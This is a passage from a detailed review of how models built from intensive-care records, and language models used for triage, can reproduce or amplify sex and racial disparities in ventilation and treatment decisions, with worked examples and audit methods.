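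Several proxies together can reveal a patient's sex more reliably than one. If a model could use them to identify the sex of 95% of patients correctly, about eight of the ten points would return. Deleting every proxy is rarely practical, because many matter medically. Staff need a patient's height, for example, to choose a safe breath size.

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted explicit mentions of race from nursing notes on nearly 58,000 Black and White patients at two hospitals, one in Boston and one in New York. Their best models could still tell the two groups apart, scoring 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York (0.5 would be chance). Some of the clues were diseases more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell anemia. Others were words such as "reddened" and "pale," which nurses wrote more often about White patients. Deleting the 25 most predictive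 words for each race lowered the Boston score only to 0.73.

Doctors could not do the same. When 42 physicians read some of the Boston notes, they identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and usually called their answer a complete guess. A doctor who checks a model's inputs is therefore unlikely to notice that they reveal race.

Adam and colleagues then simulated biased treatment decisions. They used the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients, randomly gave half of the patients an imaginary condition, and had an imaginary doctor treat White patients with the condition more often. A model trained on the notes without explicit mentions of race reproduced about a third of the bias. A ten-point gap in treatment led to a three-point gap in recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to a gap of nearly ten points. A model can therefore learn a disparity from notes that don't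 explicitly mention race, but the size of the effect in a real hospital would depend on the treatment and the notes.

Collecting more records from the disadvantaged group may not help. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, altered the training data in seven datasets, two of them medical. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones, or strengthened or weakened the proxies, and then tested the models on unaltered data. Wrong labels combined with proxies did far more harm than missing group members. In the invented hospital, another 10,000 women's charts with the same 50% ventilation rate would only make the model's estimate of that rate more precise.

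*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment with medical images that helps explain why proxies matter. Researchers relabeled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. When a model could not easily tell the groups apart, it learned what disease looks like mostly from correctly labeled patients and applied this to everyone. When it could tell them apart, its accuracy fell more for the mislabeled group.

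### From a probability to a recommendation

A hospital might turn the predictions into a rule that recommends ventilation whenever the predicted chance is above 55%. With sex in the data, the rule recommends a ventilator for every man and no woman, so the ten-point gap in the doctors' decisions becomes a 100-point gap. With sex removed but height kept, it recommends one for every tall patient and no short patient, which means 80% of men and 20% of women, still a 60-point gap.

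*Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) calls this bias amplification. In its example, a company has hired 51% of male and 49% of female applicants, and an automated system with a 50% cut-off then hires all the men and none of the women. A cut-off can also shrink a gap. In the invented hospital, a model with a 45% cut-off would recommend ventilation for everyone, which would remove the gap but add 900 ventilations that may not be needed.

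These results are extreme because all patients of the same sex or height have the same prediction. Real predictions vary with how ill each patient is. If they ranged evenly from 20% to 100% for men and from 10% to 90% for women, a 55% cut-off would select 56.25% of the men and 43.75% of the women. A 10-point gap in average predictions would become only a 12.5-point gap in selection. Amplification is therefore most serious when many patients have predictions close to the cut-off.

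Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, propose a rule of this kind for real care. Their method sorts patients into groups with similar treatment patterns and recommends the most common treatment in each group. They tried it for rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis. The method could reduce arbitrary differences between doctors, and it recommends only treatments that doctors already use for such patients. But if doctors ventilate slightly more than half of one group and slightly less than half of another, it recommends ventilation for everyone in the first group and no one in the second. They also describe a version that offers several common treatments with their probabilities and leaves the choice to the doctor, which should amplify such differences less.

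A model can also choose at random according to its predicted probabilities. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) explains that this keeps the overall proportions right but makes individual decisions less accurate, since an option with a 10% probability is still chosen about 10% of the time. In the hospital, this method would reproduce the doctors' rates of 60% and 50%, but it would assign ventilators to patients by lottery.

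### Learning from outcomes

Offline reinforcement learning uses the patients' outcomes as well as the doctors' choices. It has four basic elements:

- the state, which is what the records show about the patient at a given time;
- the action, which is the treatment;
- the reward, a number that measures how well things went;
- the value, which is the total reward that a policy can expect to collect.

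Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, applied this method to ventilator settings, with 18 possible actions that combine pressure, oxygen and breath size. In one common design they tested, the reward is +100 if a patient leaves the ICU alive and −100 if the patient dies.

Most methods of this kind estimate a value Q for each action a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the patient's next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The factor γ, usually just below 1, gives slightly less weight to later rewards. The policy then chooses the action with the highest value.

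Suppose that, within each sex, chance alone decided which patients in the invented hospital got a ventilator, and that 80% of ventilated patients and 70% of the others survived. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, ventilation has a value of 60 (80 minus 20) and no ventilation has a value of 40 (70 minus 30). A policy that maximizes value would therefore ventilate every man and every woman. The doctors' ventilation rates of 60% and 50% do not affect this choice, because the method compares only the results of each treatment.

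### How a disparity can survive

Developers keep most learned policies close to what doctors did. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model can greatly overvalue a treatment that rarely appears in the data. No one can safely test such a recommendation on patients, so developers penalize departures from recorded practice. Yan (2025) objects in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* that penalizing unusual actions makes a policy imitate clinicians and limits the discovery of better treatment.

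The penalty can also preserve part of a disparity. In one standard form, the policy multiplies the doctors' odds of giving a treatment by a factor that grows with the treatment's estimated advantage. If ventilation helps men and women equally and the factor is 3 for both, the ventilation rate rises from 60% to 82% for men and from 50% to 75% for women, so the gap narrows from ten points to seven.

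A learned policy can be almost identical to past practice. In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared their method with simply copying past decisions in a US program that coordinates care for people on low incomes. The estimated values of the two policies differed only in the sixth decimal place. This is not very surprising, since their method screens out risky situations and then learns from the actions staff took in the rest. It can make the screen count situations as safe equally often across groups, but Basu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot repair bias already in the data.

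Small groups face a further problem. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes the principle of pessimism, under which a policy gives lower ratings to treatments whose results are uncertain. Suppose a hospital has 220 patients from a minority group, doctors ventilated only 20 of them, and ventilation raises the group's survival from 70% to 80%, as it does for men. A cautious developer subtracts two standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) from each survival rate.

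| Group | Ventilated patients | Survival if ventilated, marked down | Survival if not ventilated, marked down | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 of 1,000 | 77% | 65% | Ventilate |
| Minority group | 20 of 220 | 62% | 64% | Do not ventilate |

The policy withholds a treatment from one group because doctors seldom gave it to that group, even though it works equally well in both. Pooling the two groups' data would avoid this, but it could hide any real difference in how they respond.

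Zhao (2026) points out a more basic problem in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*: the sickest patients are treated differently for reasons that records capture only partly. Suppose now that doctors in the invented hospital, instead of choosing by chance, ventilated every severely ill patient, no mildly ill patients, and only the men among the moderately ill. The records do not show these levels of illness.

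| Patients | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 500 ventilated, 200 die | 500 ventilated, 200 die |
| Moderately ill | 100 ventilated, 10 die | 100 not ventilated, 20 die |
| Mildly ill | 400 not ventilated, 20 die | 400 not ventilated, 20 die |
| Death rate on the ventilator | 35% | 40% |
| Death rate without it | 5% | 8% |

Ventilation halves the risk of death for moderately ill patients. But a model without data on how ill patients were would estimate that ventilation raises the risk by about 30 percentage points in both sexes. It would also estimate that women do worse on a ventilator than men, although the only difference is that doctors required women to be sicker before intubating them. If a hospital used these estimates to give scarce ventilators to the patients most likely to survive on them, the earlier disparity would put women at a disadvantage.

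Even recorded severity can mislead if it influences the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to train policies that choose drugs to prevent blood clots. The reward depended mainly on the patient's disability three months later, which partly reflects how severe the stroke was on arrival. In one version, the learned policy appeared to outperform the doctors by 0.0101, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on arrival, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance. Rhee did not compare men and women, but the same error could favor one group's usual treatment if that group arrives less ill.

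Choosing a reward also takes judgment. Xu and colleagues warn that small changes in its weights can produce very different policies. Their survival reward counts deaths in the ICU but not deaths after the patient leaves it, because they think a policy should be judged only on what it can control. If a hospital discharged dying patients of one group earlier than those of another, this reward would count more of that group's deaths as successes.

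A model can also learn a disparity from measurement errors. If a developer rewards a model for high oxygen readings, finger sensors that read too high in dark skin would make some Black patients appear to do well without a ventilator.

### Predicting cost instead of need

The best-known case of a badly chosen target is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management, which gives extra support to people with complex illnesses. Adam and colleagues recount that the algorithm, examined in a 2019 study, used health care costs as a stand-in for health. It did not use race as an input, yet Black patients were far less likely to be referred to the program than similar White patients.

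Cost partly reflects how sick patients are, because sicker people usually need more care, but it also depends on whether they could get that care. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $6,000. Even a model that predicted cost perfectly would rank the second patient as less in need of help, because cost measures the care patients received rather than the care they needed.

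A hospital makes the same mistake if it treats a model's prediction of who will receive a ventilator as a measure of who needs one. Recorded diagnoses can also be a poor measure of need, because a disease that no doctor looked for does not appear in the chart.

The study changed how people discuss medical algorithms, but the problem remains. Researchers have since studied how biased labels and proxies interact, and lawmakers have begun to require checks. Ceccon and colleagues note that recent regulation requires providers of high-risk AI systems to look for bias in their data but does not specify how. In June 2026, the US health policy organization KFF released a podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, in which Ziad Obermeyer, who worked on the 2019 study, returned to discuss how far the industry has come.

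### Missing patients and missing results

A model can learn only from patients who appear in its data. Suppose doctors admit 80 of every 100 men and 70 of every 100 women who need intensive care, and then treat everyone they admit equally. A model trained on ICU records would not learn this disparity, because the records leave out the women who were turned away. Its recommendations could be fair to admitted patients without helping the women who were never admitted.

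Even when patients are in the data, their results may be missing because a doctor's decision determines whose outcomes are known. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines it in models that use the heart's electrical tracing to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors may test a patient with a normal tracing because something else worries them, such as the patient's history. Tested patients with normal tracings therefore have the disease more often than untested patients with normal tracings, and a model trained only on tested patients can learn that a normal tracing is a sign of danger.

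Developers sometimes count untested patients as healthy. Suppose 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have sepsis, and doctors order the necessary test for 80% of the sick men and 60% of the sick women. The records then show 16 men and 12 women with sepsis, and a model trained on them would underestimate women's risk by more than men's. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes estimating the missing results by modeling how doctors decide whom to test, and evaluates the method in simulations and on a sepsis task. Such corrections are less accurate when the model of doctors' decisions is wrong.

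### Feedback

Once a hospital uses a model, the model's recommendations affect the records that developers will use to train the next one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term performative prediction for predictions that change what they are meant to predict. For example, if a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold a ventilator, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct.

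Suppose doctors in the invented hospital follow the 55% rule for half of their patients and treat the rest as before. They now ventilate 80% of the men (all of one half and 60% of the other) and 25% of the women. A new model trained on these records would predict the same rates, so even if it only displayed probabilities, the gap between its predictions for men and women would start at 55 points instead of ten.

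*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a related loop in which decisions leave fewer people from one group in each new round of data, and the group may eventually disappear from the data. In intensive care, this could happen if a model discouraged admissions from one group and developers retrained it only on admitted patients. Zhao adds that giving a group fewer resources can lower the benefit recorded for that group, which then seems to justify giving it even less.

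Hospitals can reduce this risk by recording what the model recommended, whether the doctor followed it, and why. Without that information, a developer cannot separate the doctors' judgment from the old model's influence.

### When biased records lead to a fairer model

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that training on biased decisions can make a model more favorable to the group the decisions were biased against. They consider police officers who search pedestrians for contraband and need less suspicion to search a Black person than a White person. The officers also notice suspicious behavior that the records leave out. The White people they search have therefore behaved more suspiciously, on average, than the Black people they search, and carry contraband more often than their recorded characteristics would suggest. A model trained on the results of these searches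 learns a lower risk for Black people than it would if the officers were unbiased.

Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and it depends on what the developer trains the model to predict. If the model predicts whom officers will search, or if the developer assumes that people who were not searched carried nothing, more bias in the searches produces more bias in the model. Rambachan and Roth confirmed all three results in a simulation based on New York police records, in which they varied the officers' bias.

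The proof assumes that the recorded outcome is correct and that the model's inputs include each person's race or data that fully determine it. It shows only that greater bias among officers makes the model more favorable to the people they targeted, not that the model is fair.

In the hospital with unrecorded severity, women on ventilators died more often than men (40% against 35%) because doctors had required them to be sicker before ventilating them. This difference moves women up the priority list if a hospital treats a high predicted risk of death as a sign of need, and down if it favors patients with the best predicted chance of survival. Bias reversal could therefore help or harm women. Ventilation is also harder to analyze than a police search, because a ventilator affects whether the patient dies, while a search does not change what someone was carrying.

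For two groups with equal need and equal benefit from treatment, these mechanisms lead to the following expectations:

| What the model learns from | Conditions | Expected effect on the treatment gap |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | It has group membership or strong proxies, and doctors follow its probabilities | Stays about the same |
| Doctors' decisions | Neither group membership nor proxies are available | Disappears |
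| Doctors' decisions | A cut-off falls between the groups' typical predictions | Widens |
| Cost or recorded diagnosis | One group has less access to care or testing | Persists, and may widen |
| Outcomes | Reasons for treatment are recorded, measurement is equally good, and both groups have enough examples of each treatment | Narrows or disappears |
| Outcomes | Important reasons for treatment are missing | Could narrow, widen or reverse |

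If need differs, equal treatment rates are the wrong goal. Suppose a second hospital also ventilates 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, but these are exactly the patients who benefit. A developer who forced both rates to 55% would take ventilators from 50 men who need them and put 50 women through a dangerous procedure that would not help them. The benefit-fair policy in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* is designed to avoid this error. Zhao notes that equal treatment, equal benefit and equal health require different policies, and that developers should disclose which they have chosen. A developer who has only ventilation records cannot make that choice safely, because both hospitals' records show the same rates.

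## Audits of models built from intensive care records

A model trained on records of past care can reproduce disparities in that care, and an audit checks whether it does. Most published audits in intensive care examine models that predict an outcome, such as death in hospital. Models that recommend treatment affect patients more directly, but audits of them appear to be rare. A good audit result for a predictive model is little evidence about treatment, because a model can predict deaths equally well in women and men without showing whether either group needs more ventilation.

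### Measures of fairness between groups

The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC. Researchers take every pair of one patient who died and one who survived, and count how often the model gave the patient who died the higher risk. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For an audit, researchers calculate the AUC separately for each group.

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't measure whether they are too high or too low. Calibration means that predicted risks match actual death rates. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% die, and this should hold in every group.

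A hospital that acts on predictions also needs a cut-off above which the model flags a patient as high-risk. The true-positive rate is the share of patients flagged among those who died, and the false-positive rate is the share flagged among survivors. Some auditors ask only for equal true-positive rates between groups (equal opportunity), while others want both rates to be equal (equalized odds). Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, regardless of patients' outcomes.

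The table shows how these measures can disagree. It uses invented groups of 1,000 patients and a cut-off of 20%.

| Group | True risk of death | Predicted risk | AUC | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 30% for 200 patients, 5% for 800 | Correct | 0.72 | 60 of 100 | 140 of 900 |
| Younger women | 30% for 200 patients, 5% for 800 | Half the true risk | 0.72 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
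| Older men | 30% for 400 patients, 5% for 600 | Correct | 0.74 | 120 of 150 | 280 of 850 |

The model ranks the younger women by risk as accurately as it ranks the younger men, but it flags none of the younger women who die. Its predicted risks are accurate for the older men, but it flags a larger share of both those who die and those who survive, because more of these men are at high risk. When death rates differ between groups, even a well-calibrated model will usually have unequal true-positive and false-positive rates. Auditors therefore have to decide which kind of equality matters for the model's purpose.

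### Predicting death in hospital

*MIMIC-IF* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2021) audited five neural networks that predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data. The data covered 43,005 ICU stays in MIMIC-IV, and about 7% of the patients died. The networks' inputs included ethnicity, sex, insurance and marital status.

Meng and colleagues also found that Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to receive ventilation and received it for less time on average. This evidence is weaker than that from the later cohort studies, because the comparison did not adjust for illness and counted plain oxygen as ventilation. Meng and colleagues nevertheless judged the mortality models generally fair. Across the five models combined, the largest difference in AUC between groups was 0.08. The models were more accurate for patients under 55 than for older ones. Groups with higher mortality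 tended to have lower AUCs (correlation −0.92), while group size made little difference.

Predictions can be fair even when treatment is unequal, because the models predict what happens to patients under the care they actually get. Suppose ventilation lowers the risk of death from 40% to 20% in some severely ill patients, and doctors ventilate 80% of the White patients and 60% of the Black patients. Then 24% of the White patients and 28% of the Black patients die. A model that predicts these rates is perfectly calibrated, even though the extra deaths among Black patients occur because they are ventilated less often.

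The finding of fairness is also based only on AUC, and combining the models hid some poor results. Among patients with blood cancers or metastatic cancer, the combined AUC gap was 0.11. But one model, AutoInt, scored 0.80 for these patients overall and 0.55, barely better than chance, for the smallest demographic group. The best model scored 0.88 overall and 0.86 for that group. A small group has few deaths, so random variation may have contributed to AutoInt's low score, but a hospital would use one model, not a combination of five.

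*Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (Van Schaik, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at Philips and Microsoft built fairness checks into the routine monitoring of a mortality model. The model, trained on eICU, estimates how many deaths to expect among an ICU's patients so that managers can compare the estimate with the actual number. Its AUC was 0.922 for women and 0.925 for other patients. Race was not an input, and the AUC ranged from 0.922 for White patients to 0.934 for Native American patients. The table shows the results when the team flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 5%.

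| Group | All patients flagged | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 21.6% | 86.7% | 17.4% |
| Black | 21.3% | 87.5% | 17.5% |
| Hispanic | 18.3% | 84.9% | 14.6% |
| Native American | 20.0% | 86.9% | 16.2% |
| White | 20.3% | 85.0% | 16.5% |

These gaps are only a few percentage points, and without sample sizes or intervals we can't tell which could be due to chance. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest adding sample sizes to future versions. Diagnosis made a much larger difference. The model flagged 86% of patients admitted after cardiac arrest but only 1% of those with diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that doctors can usually treat successfully. Demographic parity between these two groups would make no sense, because their risks differ.

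The paper does not report calibration within each group, which matters more than AUC for comparing hospitals. If the model underestimated the risk for Black patients, a hospital that treated many of them would have more deaths than predicted and look worse than it was. Good calibration could also conceal poor care. If Black patients received worse care at most hospitals and other data revealed race, the model's predictions could include the additional deaths.

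Van Schaik and colleagues also examined errors in how staff record consciousness. The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 3 for a completely unresponsive patient to 15 for a fully responsive one. Staff cannot properly score a heavily sedated patient, but some enter a 3 anyway, which makes the patient appear to be in a coma. An older model flagged 36% of survivors in ICUs where scores of 3 were most common, compared with 15% in ICUs where they were least common. The newer model, designed to withstand this error, flagged 18% and 10%, respectively.

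The same error could affect racial groups differently. Ramadurai and colleagues found that Black patients were more deeply sedated than comparable White patients, so staff might record false comas more often for Black patients. A mortality model would then overestimate their risk. Van Schaik and colleagues compared this error only across ICUs, but other auditors could use the same method to compare racial groups.

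### Predicting time on the ventilator

In *Unmasking Societal Biases in Respiratory Support for ICU Patients*, Moukheiber, Moukheiber and colleagues (2025) audited models more closely tied to decisions about ventilation. Using MIMIC-IV, they trained one set of models on 4,930 patients to predict from the first day in the ICU whether ventilation would last more than 14 days. They trained another set on 2,358 patients to predict successful weaning, meaning that a patient neither died nor needed the tube again within seven days of its removal. The best model for each task had an AUC of 0.78.

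The audit covered four personal characteristics and eight features of the area where a patient lived, such as its employment rate. It compared the share of patients flagged, the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate. The table lists the groups that each model favored, according to the paper.

| Characteristic | Prolonged ventilation | Successful weaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Men |
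| Race | Non-White | Non-White |
| Age | Younger | Older |
| Language | Non-English speakers | Non-English speakers |
| Local employment | High | High |
| Local use of public assistance or food stamps | High | Low |
| Distance from a medical-surgical ICU | Near | Far |
| Local smoking | Low | High |
| Local deaths from firearms | Few | Many |

White, male or wealthier patients have no consistent advantage, and several results reverse between the two tasks. "Favoring" is also a misleading word, because a model that correctly identifies more of the women who will need long ventilation might help them if staff use the warning to plan their care, but could harm them if doctors treat it as a reason to stop treatment.

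The paper gives the sizes of the gaps only in charts, and some of the gaps may be due to chance. Twelve characteristics, three measures and two tasks make 72 comparisons, and with 95% intervals, about four would appear to show a gap even if none existed. The models were tested on a fifth of the patients, or roughly 470 for weaning, so some groups must have been small.

Long ventilation also depends partly on treatment decisions, such as when doctors try to remove the tube and whether they and the family agree to stop treatment. It depends on survival too, since a patient who dies on day 3 never reaches day 15. A model can therefore be equally accurate for two groups because its predictions correctly reflect differences in how doctors treat them.

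*Evaluating the Fairness of the MIMIC-IV Dataset and a Baseline Algorithm* (Kakadiaris, 2024) tested a model that predicts whether an ICU stay will last four days or more. The model did not use race, sex or insurance as inputs. It identified 69% of the long stays among patients on Medicaid but 55% among those on Medicare. Most people on Medicare are older, so age or illness could explain this gap. The paper also suggests a difference between Black and White patients, but it reports the same rate, 57%, for both.

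Kakadiaris also found that Black patients had fewer laboratory tests and received fewer drugs in their first 24 hours. If these patients needed as much care as others, the records give a model less information about them, and leaving race out of the inputs does not fix that.

### Learning one group's treatment and applying it to another

When researchers apply a model of one group's treatment to another group's charts, as Jeong and colleagues propose, they need a way to measure how far its recommendations differ from the care those patients received. One measure that Jeong and colleagues suggest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a treatment that a patient either gets or does not get, it is

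D = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

where p is the actual chance of treatment and q is the chance under the learned policy. If doctors ventilated 50% of some women and the policy learned from men would ventilate 60%, D is 0.02. But D is also 0.02 if the policy would ventilate 40%. The measure shows that treatment differed without showing which group got more, so an audit also needs the plain difference in rates.

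Jeong and colleagues tested how well a model could imitate doctors' use of fluids and blood pressure drugs in sepsis. The model predicted, with an AUC of 0.83, which of 25 dose combinations doctors chose. They left the comparison between groups to future work. Simple charts of the doses showed that women generally received less of the blood pressure drugs than men and similar amounts of fluid for most of the period. These charts were not adjusted for illness, so they justify further study but are not evidence of a disparity.

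A model trained on men's charts also makes errors on new male patients, and the same kind of error will account for some of the mismatch between its output and the care women received. Researchers who complete the comparison should therefore hold back some men's charts from training as a control, test the model on those as well, and count only the additional mismatch for women.

### VentPilot

Most learned ventilation policies choose settings for patients already on a ventilator, so gaps in breath size, oxygen levels and time on the machine are more relevant to them than the gap in who is intubated. The intubation gap still affects these policies indirectly, because it determines whose records they are trained on.

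Researchers from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU published VentPilot on October 1, 2026. The system uses offline reinforcement learning and takes account of intensivists' preferences. The study covered 4,296 adults, according to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods. The team developed the system on 3,002 patients and tested it on the records of 283 in Seoul and 1,011 at Mayo.

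Patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. Ventilator-free days are usually the days, out of 28, on which a patient is alive and off the ventilator, with a score of zero for anyone who dies. The researchers compared VentPilot's advice with past care, in which no doctor had used it, and weighted the patients to make the groups more alike.

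The result is only an association, because doctors may follow a standard course more often in patients who are easier to treat. Suppose 100 patients who are easy to treat have 20 ventilator-free days each and 100 who are difficult to treat have eight, whatever the ventilator settings. If care matches the advice for 80 of the first group and 30 of the second, patients whose care matched average 16.7 ventilator-free days and the others average 10.7. The advice seems to add six days, although it has no effect. Weighting corrects this only if the records show which patients were difficult to treat.

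The VentPilot team also estimated the total reward that the policy would earn, and by this estimate too, VentPilot did better than the doctors. The estimate comes from the same records and is measured in units of reward, not days. According to Nonalgorithmic, the team acknowledges the limits of a retrospective study and calls for clinical evaluation of safety, usability and impact.

The commentary gives no results by sex or race. A 3.1-day average could hide a larger benefit for men and none for women, or the reverse. The Seoul cohort could support only a rough comparison between the sexes and is probably of little use for comparing US racial groups.

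### Other learned ventilation policies

An older system, VentAI, shows why results by sex would be useful. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (2021) describes VentAI, which chooses oxygen, pressure and breath size, and reports an estimated return of 83.3 for VentAI's policy and 51.1 for doctors. VentAI chose breaths of 5 to 7.5 mL per kilogram of ideal body weight about three times as often as doctors did, and breaths of 7.5 to 10 mL per kilogram about half as often.

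Women get oversized breaths more often than men, so a policy like VentAI's could narrow the gap, as long as staff enter the correct height. According to Wiki Journal Club's *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, 36% of the Boston patients whose records were used to build VentAI were women, and the patients' breaths averaged 8.3 mL per kilogram. Researchers could test whether women would benefit more by counting the oversized breaths that the policy would prevent in each sex.

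Newer systems control more settings or use other rewards. In *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2026) optimize six settings and base the reward on ventilator-free days and physiological targets. They call their approach more "equitable," meaning that it balances clinical goals, not that it treats groups of patients equally.

Xu and colleagues had a language model write the reward functions for three treatment tasks, including ventilator settings for 2,168 eICU patients. The resulting policies scored 60% to 77% higher than clinicians. The score comes from weighted importance sampling, a way to estimate how a new policy would perform from records of what doctors did:

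estimated return = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Gᵢ is the total reward for patient i. The weight wᵢ compares how likely the policy and the doctors were to make that patient's recorded series of treatment choices, so patients whose treatment was close to what the policy recommends count most.

Few patients may have received the policy's recommended setting at every decision. If doctors chose that setting half the time at each of ten decisions, only one patient in 1,024 would match throughout, or about two of the 2,168. Doctors often leave settings unchanged for hours, so the real number is probably higher. But an estimate based on a small part of the sample can become useless when an auditor divides those patients by sex and race.

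The reward can also treat groups differently. Xu and colleagues' reward gives less credit for good measurements as they age, to avoid relying on outdated information. Doctors in Boston repeated lactate tests slightly less often in women than in comparable men, so the same recovery could earn less reward in a woman. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2024) judged a policy by gains in the finger sensor's oxygen reading. Because the sensor can misread oxygen in patients with dark skin, this test could miss those whose low oxygen the policy had failed to correct.

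Some teams test policies on simulated patients. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use digital twins, computer models of individual patients. Chang and Kuo, in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, built a simulator that predicts a patient's next condition from what happened to the most similar past patients. If most of those patients were men, a woman's simulated response may be based on men's responses. Nonalgorithmic cites a review's broader objection that testing a policy in the simulator used to optimize it provides no independent confirmation.

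This research also draws on a narrow set of data. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2022 review, found six papers on treatment decisions in intensive care, mostly about drug doses and when to remove a breathing tube. All six used data from US patients, and five relied on earlier versions of the Boston database. An audit based on the same hospital's records could not show how a treatment policy built from them would work elsewhere.

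### What an audit of a treatment policy needs

Few analyses have examined which patients a learned policy would treat. In one, Plečko and Bareinboim compared ventilation rates for women and men, but they had designed the policy themselves to study fairness. Developers of systems meant for the bedside could publish a similar comparison, since they already have their policies' recommendations and usually know each patient's sex.

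A sufficient audit would start with patients whose records were not used for training, preferably from several hospitals. For a policy on intubation, auditors would compare how often it recommends the procedure for women and men with similar illness, then compare that gap with the gap in doctors' decisions. For a policy on ventilator settings, they would calculate the recommended breath size relative to measured height and count how often it exceeds the safe limit in each group. Changing only the recorded sex and checking whether the recommendation changes is not enough, because height or other data may serve as a proxy for sex.

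Auditors need to know whether a gap in treatment between groups is justified. They should separate patients who refused a breathing tube from those who wanted one, and check oxygen readings against arterial samples where both exist. They should test whether patients with the same expected benefit have the same chance of treatment. They should also check the benefit estimates within each group, because errors could make an unfair policy look fair. The audit should report each group's effective sample size for every result.

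A fair policy can still lead to unequal care if doctors follow it more often for one group than another. Suppose it recommends ventilation for 60% of men and 60% of women, and doctors never ventilate a patient without that recommendation. If they accept 90% of the recommendations for men and 75% for women, they will ventilate 54% of the men and 45% of the women. Auditors cannot detect this from records alone before a hospital starts using the policy, so they need a trial in which doctors see the advice.

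A randomized trial would also show whether the advice helps patients, but it would have to be large to compare groups. Even with equal numbers of women and men, detecting a difference between their benefits takes about four times as many patients as detecting an average benefit of the same size. For a small minority group, the number would be even higher. Researchers could pool the results of several trials if they recorded sex, race, height and treatment limitations the same way in each.

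## Tests that change only the patient's race or sex in prompts to language models

Doctors can also ask a general-purpose language model for advice, even if it wasn't trained on hospital records. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large amount of general text. They then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, and this tuning usually discourages discriminatory answers. Either the text or the tuning can affect how the model responds to a patient's race or sex, so its response may differ from a doctor's.

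To measure this response, researchers give a model the same case several times and change only one word, such as "White" to "Black" in "a 47-year-old White male." Any systematic change in the answer must come from that word. Physicians have taken similar tests, but a doctor who saw every version would notice the pattern, while a model can answer each version in a new conversation, with no memory of the others.

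Language models choose their words partly at random, so answers can differ even when the prompt does not. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* compared answers to pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity. Reviewers judged that the answers should have been the same for 91% of the pairs, but most differed in content. Some of those differences would probably have appeared even if the researchers had asked the same question twice. Researchers therefore need to ask each version of a question more than once and check whether the answers tend to differ in one direction.

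These tests also need to change as little of the prompt as possible. In one pair from *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias, a 59-year-old woman named Keisha becomes a 59-year-old man named DeShawn. If the model responds to something about one of the names, the test will count that as a response to sex.

### Teams of models and "disparity laundering"

Most of these tests concern triage, in which emergency staff decide how soon each patient needs care. Many US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for a patient who needs resuscitation to 5 for one who can safely wait.

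*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 120 cases from the emergency records that accompany MIMIC-IV. Each case had five versions, four naming a race or ethnicity and one naming none. Some developers now build teams of models that discuss a case, expecting the discussion to correct individual errors. In the study's teams, five copies of a model answered separately, revised their answers over two rounds and passed them to a final step that made the team's decision. The study compared four team arrangements, which differed in which of the other copies' answers each copy could see.

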